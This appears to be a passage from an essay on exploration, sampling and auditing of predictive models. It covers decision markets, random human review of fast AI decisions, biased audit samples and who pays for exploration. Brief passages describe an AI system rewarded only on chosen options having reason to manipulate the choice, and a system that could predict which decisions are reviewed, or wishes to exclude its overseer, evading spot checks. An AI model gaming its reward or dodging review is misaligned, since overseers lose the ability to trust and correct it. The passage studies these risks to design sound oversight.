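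*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market forecast is a 60 percent chance of finishing on time for A and 80 percent for B. An expert believes A's chance is 70 percent and agrees with the forecast for B. If the expert says so, the manager hires B, and the correction about A earns nothing. If the expert instead claims that B's chance is only 65 percent, the manager hires A, and the expert gets paid for the correction about A. Because B isn't hired, nobody finds out that the expert's forecast about B was false.

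The remedy is to give each option some chance of being chosen and divide the expert's score by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favourite 95 percent of the time and the other developer 5 percent of the time. Under a common scoring rule with a suitable prize, correcting A's forecast from 60 to 70 percent is worth $200 on average. The correction pays $4,000 in one case out of 20 if A is not the favourite, and about $211 in 19 cases out of 20 if A is. The average is the same either way, so the expert gains nothing by making A the favourite, and the false forecast about B costs the expert $450 on average.

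Dividing by the chance of selection is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to payments. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can make honesty the uniquely best choice unless every option keeps some chance of selection. Two experts who disagree only about an option with no chance of selection would expect the same payment for any given forecast, so no scheme could give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

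This honesty can be expensive. If an option had a 0.1 percent chance of being chosen, the decision-maker must multiply the score by 1,000, and the worst-case payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a related quantity instead, so that the decision-maker can always pick the best option. This works only if the related quantity is a good guide to the result. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker can also ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay according to how it turns out. The expert then has a reason to name the best option, but the decision-maker gets no reliable forecast for the options it turns down.

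These results concern experts who care only about their payment. An ordinary credit model has no such motive. But if a company pays outside forecasters only for accuracy on the options it chooses, they have a reason to influence its choice. So does an AI system rewarded this way during training.

### Asking a person on a random few occasions

In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes random checks for systems that act too fast for human approval, such as those that trade assets. For every decision, the system predicts what a human overseer would say and acts on that prediction. It then actually asks the overseer with a small probability, perhaps 0.001 percent. The answer can arrive long after the decision, so the overseer has time to think it through.

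The system must not be able to tell in advance which decisions will be drawn for review. Otherwise it could predict well on those and badly on the rest. An unpredictable draw makes the reviewed decisions a fair sample of all decisions.

Christiano argues that the chance of asking an overseer can't fall to zero, because overseers need practice to stay competent and the system needs examples of their judgement to learn from. He expects an advanced system to need few examples, because it can also learn what people want from other sources. Many similar systems could also use the same reviews, so each system's share of the reviewing would be very small.

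At 0.001 percent, a system that makes 10 million decisions a year would consult a person about 100 times. If reviewers found no mistakes in those 100 decisions, the error rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3 percent, or 300,000 bad decisions a year. A type of mistake that occurred 50 times a year would have about a one in 2,000 chance of being reviewed in any given year. A rate this low suits frequent decisions with small consequences. For rare and disastrous mistakes, an operator would need to review the riskiest decisions much more often, and before the system acts. The proposal also assumes that the system cooperates. Christiano acknowledges that a system inclined to exclude its overseer would still have many opportunities to do so.

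### How sampling schemes fail

Few researchers have tested remedies for feedback loops long enough to see whether the remedies last. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Fewer than a third of those 24 measured both performance and fairness. Nearly all of the 24 concerned recommendations, so they provide little evidence about lending or medicine.

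A sample is most directly biased when the model chooses the cases and nobody records their chance of selection. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the effect of this bias when someone uses the labels to compare two models. Suppose the better model leads by 2 percentage points, but the choice of cases favours the worse one by 3 points. More labels then make the wrong conclusion look more certain. If the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of picking the worse model is 58 percent with 100 labels, 84 percent with 2,500 and 98 percent with 10,000.

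Current AI agents may also choose samples badly. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), language-model agents had a limited number of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 to 86 percent of its measurements on candidates it had already tested, depending on the instructions. Across all models and instructions, too little exploration explained at least 89 percent of the gap between the agents' final picks and the best candidate. An organization that lets an agent direct its audits should therefore keep part of the budget for a random sample that the agent can't influence.

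Even a random sample will understate the model's error rate if reviewers see the model's prediction first and defer to it. If the model is wrong in 30 of 300 cases and reviewers let half of those errors stand, they will report an error rate of 5 percent instead of 10. Auditing 3,000 cases would narrow the margin of error without correcting this bias. Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the prediction. If that is impractical, the organization can hide the prediction from a random half of the reviewers and compare the error rates the two groups report.

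When audits find few errors, a manager may cut them to save money. Suppose the manager cuts audits from 300 a year to 30, and the error rate then rises from almost nothing to 5 percent. The full programme would have found about 15 errors in the first year, while the smaller one has a 21 percent chance of finding none. The IRS took a similar risk when it stopped its random audits in the 1990s.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an extreme version, in which the correct answers for certain patterns of predictions suddenly reversed. A selector that relied on its old labels did not buy new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72.21 to 22.54 percent. Accuracy recovered to 67.66 percent when the selector gave older labels steadily less weight. In a similar test, selectors that routinely bought a few labels as a check were choosing the best rule again within ten batches in 92 percent of runs. During stable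 periods, the checks lowered accuracy by only about 0.12 points. The minimum audit budget should therefore depend on how quickly conditions could change and how much harm an unnoticed error could do, rather than on how few errors the last audit found.

### Costs to people who never agreed

The lender's $96,000 figure doesn't include the harm to the 120 people who default. Asking applicants to consent to an experimental loan could bias the sample, as it could with random medical tests. The lender could promise to forgive defaults, but that would give borrowers less reason to repay and so change the outcome the lender wants to measure. Waiving fees after a default avoids most of this problem, as long as borrowers don't come to expect it.

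Exploration is easier to defend when it gives someone a benefit that the model would deny than when it takes one away. Even then, other people may bear the risk. If a court randomly releases a few defendants whose risk scores are just above the cutoff for detention, the defendants gain, but a future victim has no say. Courts should therefore exclude defendants flagged for a risk of violence from random release.

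In Feit and Berman's calculation, the company that runs the test also bears the losses from its mistakes. A company that can shift those losses to customers will run larger tests than it should. It should include customers' losses in its calculation and compensate customers where it can.

### Who should pay when others benefit

An organization that pays the whole cost of exploration but receives only part of the benefit will explore too little. If a lender lends to someone with no credit history and the person repays, competitors can see the repayment in the credit bureau's records and offer the next loan, so each lender would prefer that another make the first one.

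Pooling can reduce the total cost substantially. If ten similar lenders each made 60 random loans and shared the results, they would have 600 labels and a margin of error of 3.2 points, for $9,600 each instead of $96,000. This works only if their refused applicants are similar, so each lender would still need some labels of its own to check that they are. Pooling also exposes fewer people to a worse option. By Feit and Berman's formula, ten companies with 60,000 customers each should use about 23,000 people in total if they test two options separately. If the same option is best for all of them, a shared test needs only about 7,600.

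The organizations that use the predictions should pay for exploration and auditing in proportion to their use. When a vendor sells one model to many customers, the simplest arrangement is for the vendor to run the audits and include the cost in the price. But a vendor has a reason to find few errors, so an independent body should draw the sample and publish the results. Public money is appropriate when much of the benefit goes to people who never use the model, as with a precedent or an accurate estimate of how common a disease is. The people in the sample should not have to pay, because they already give their time and data and take on some risk.
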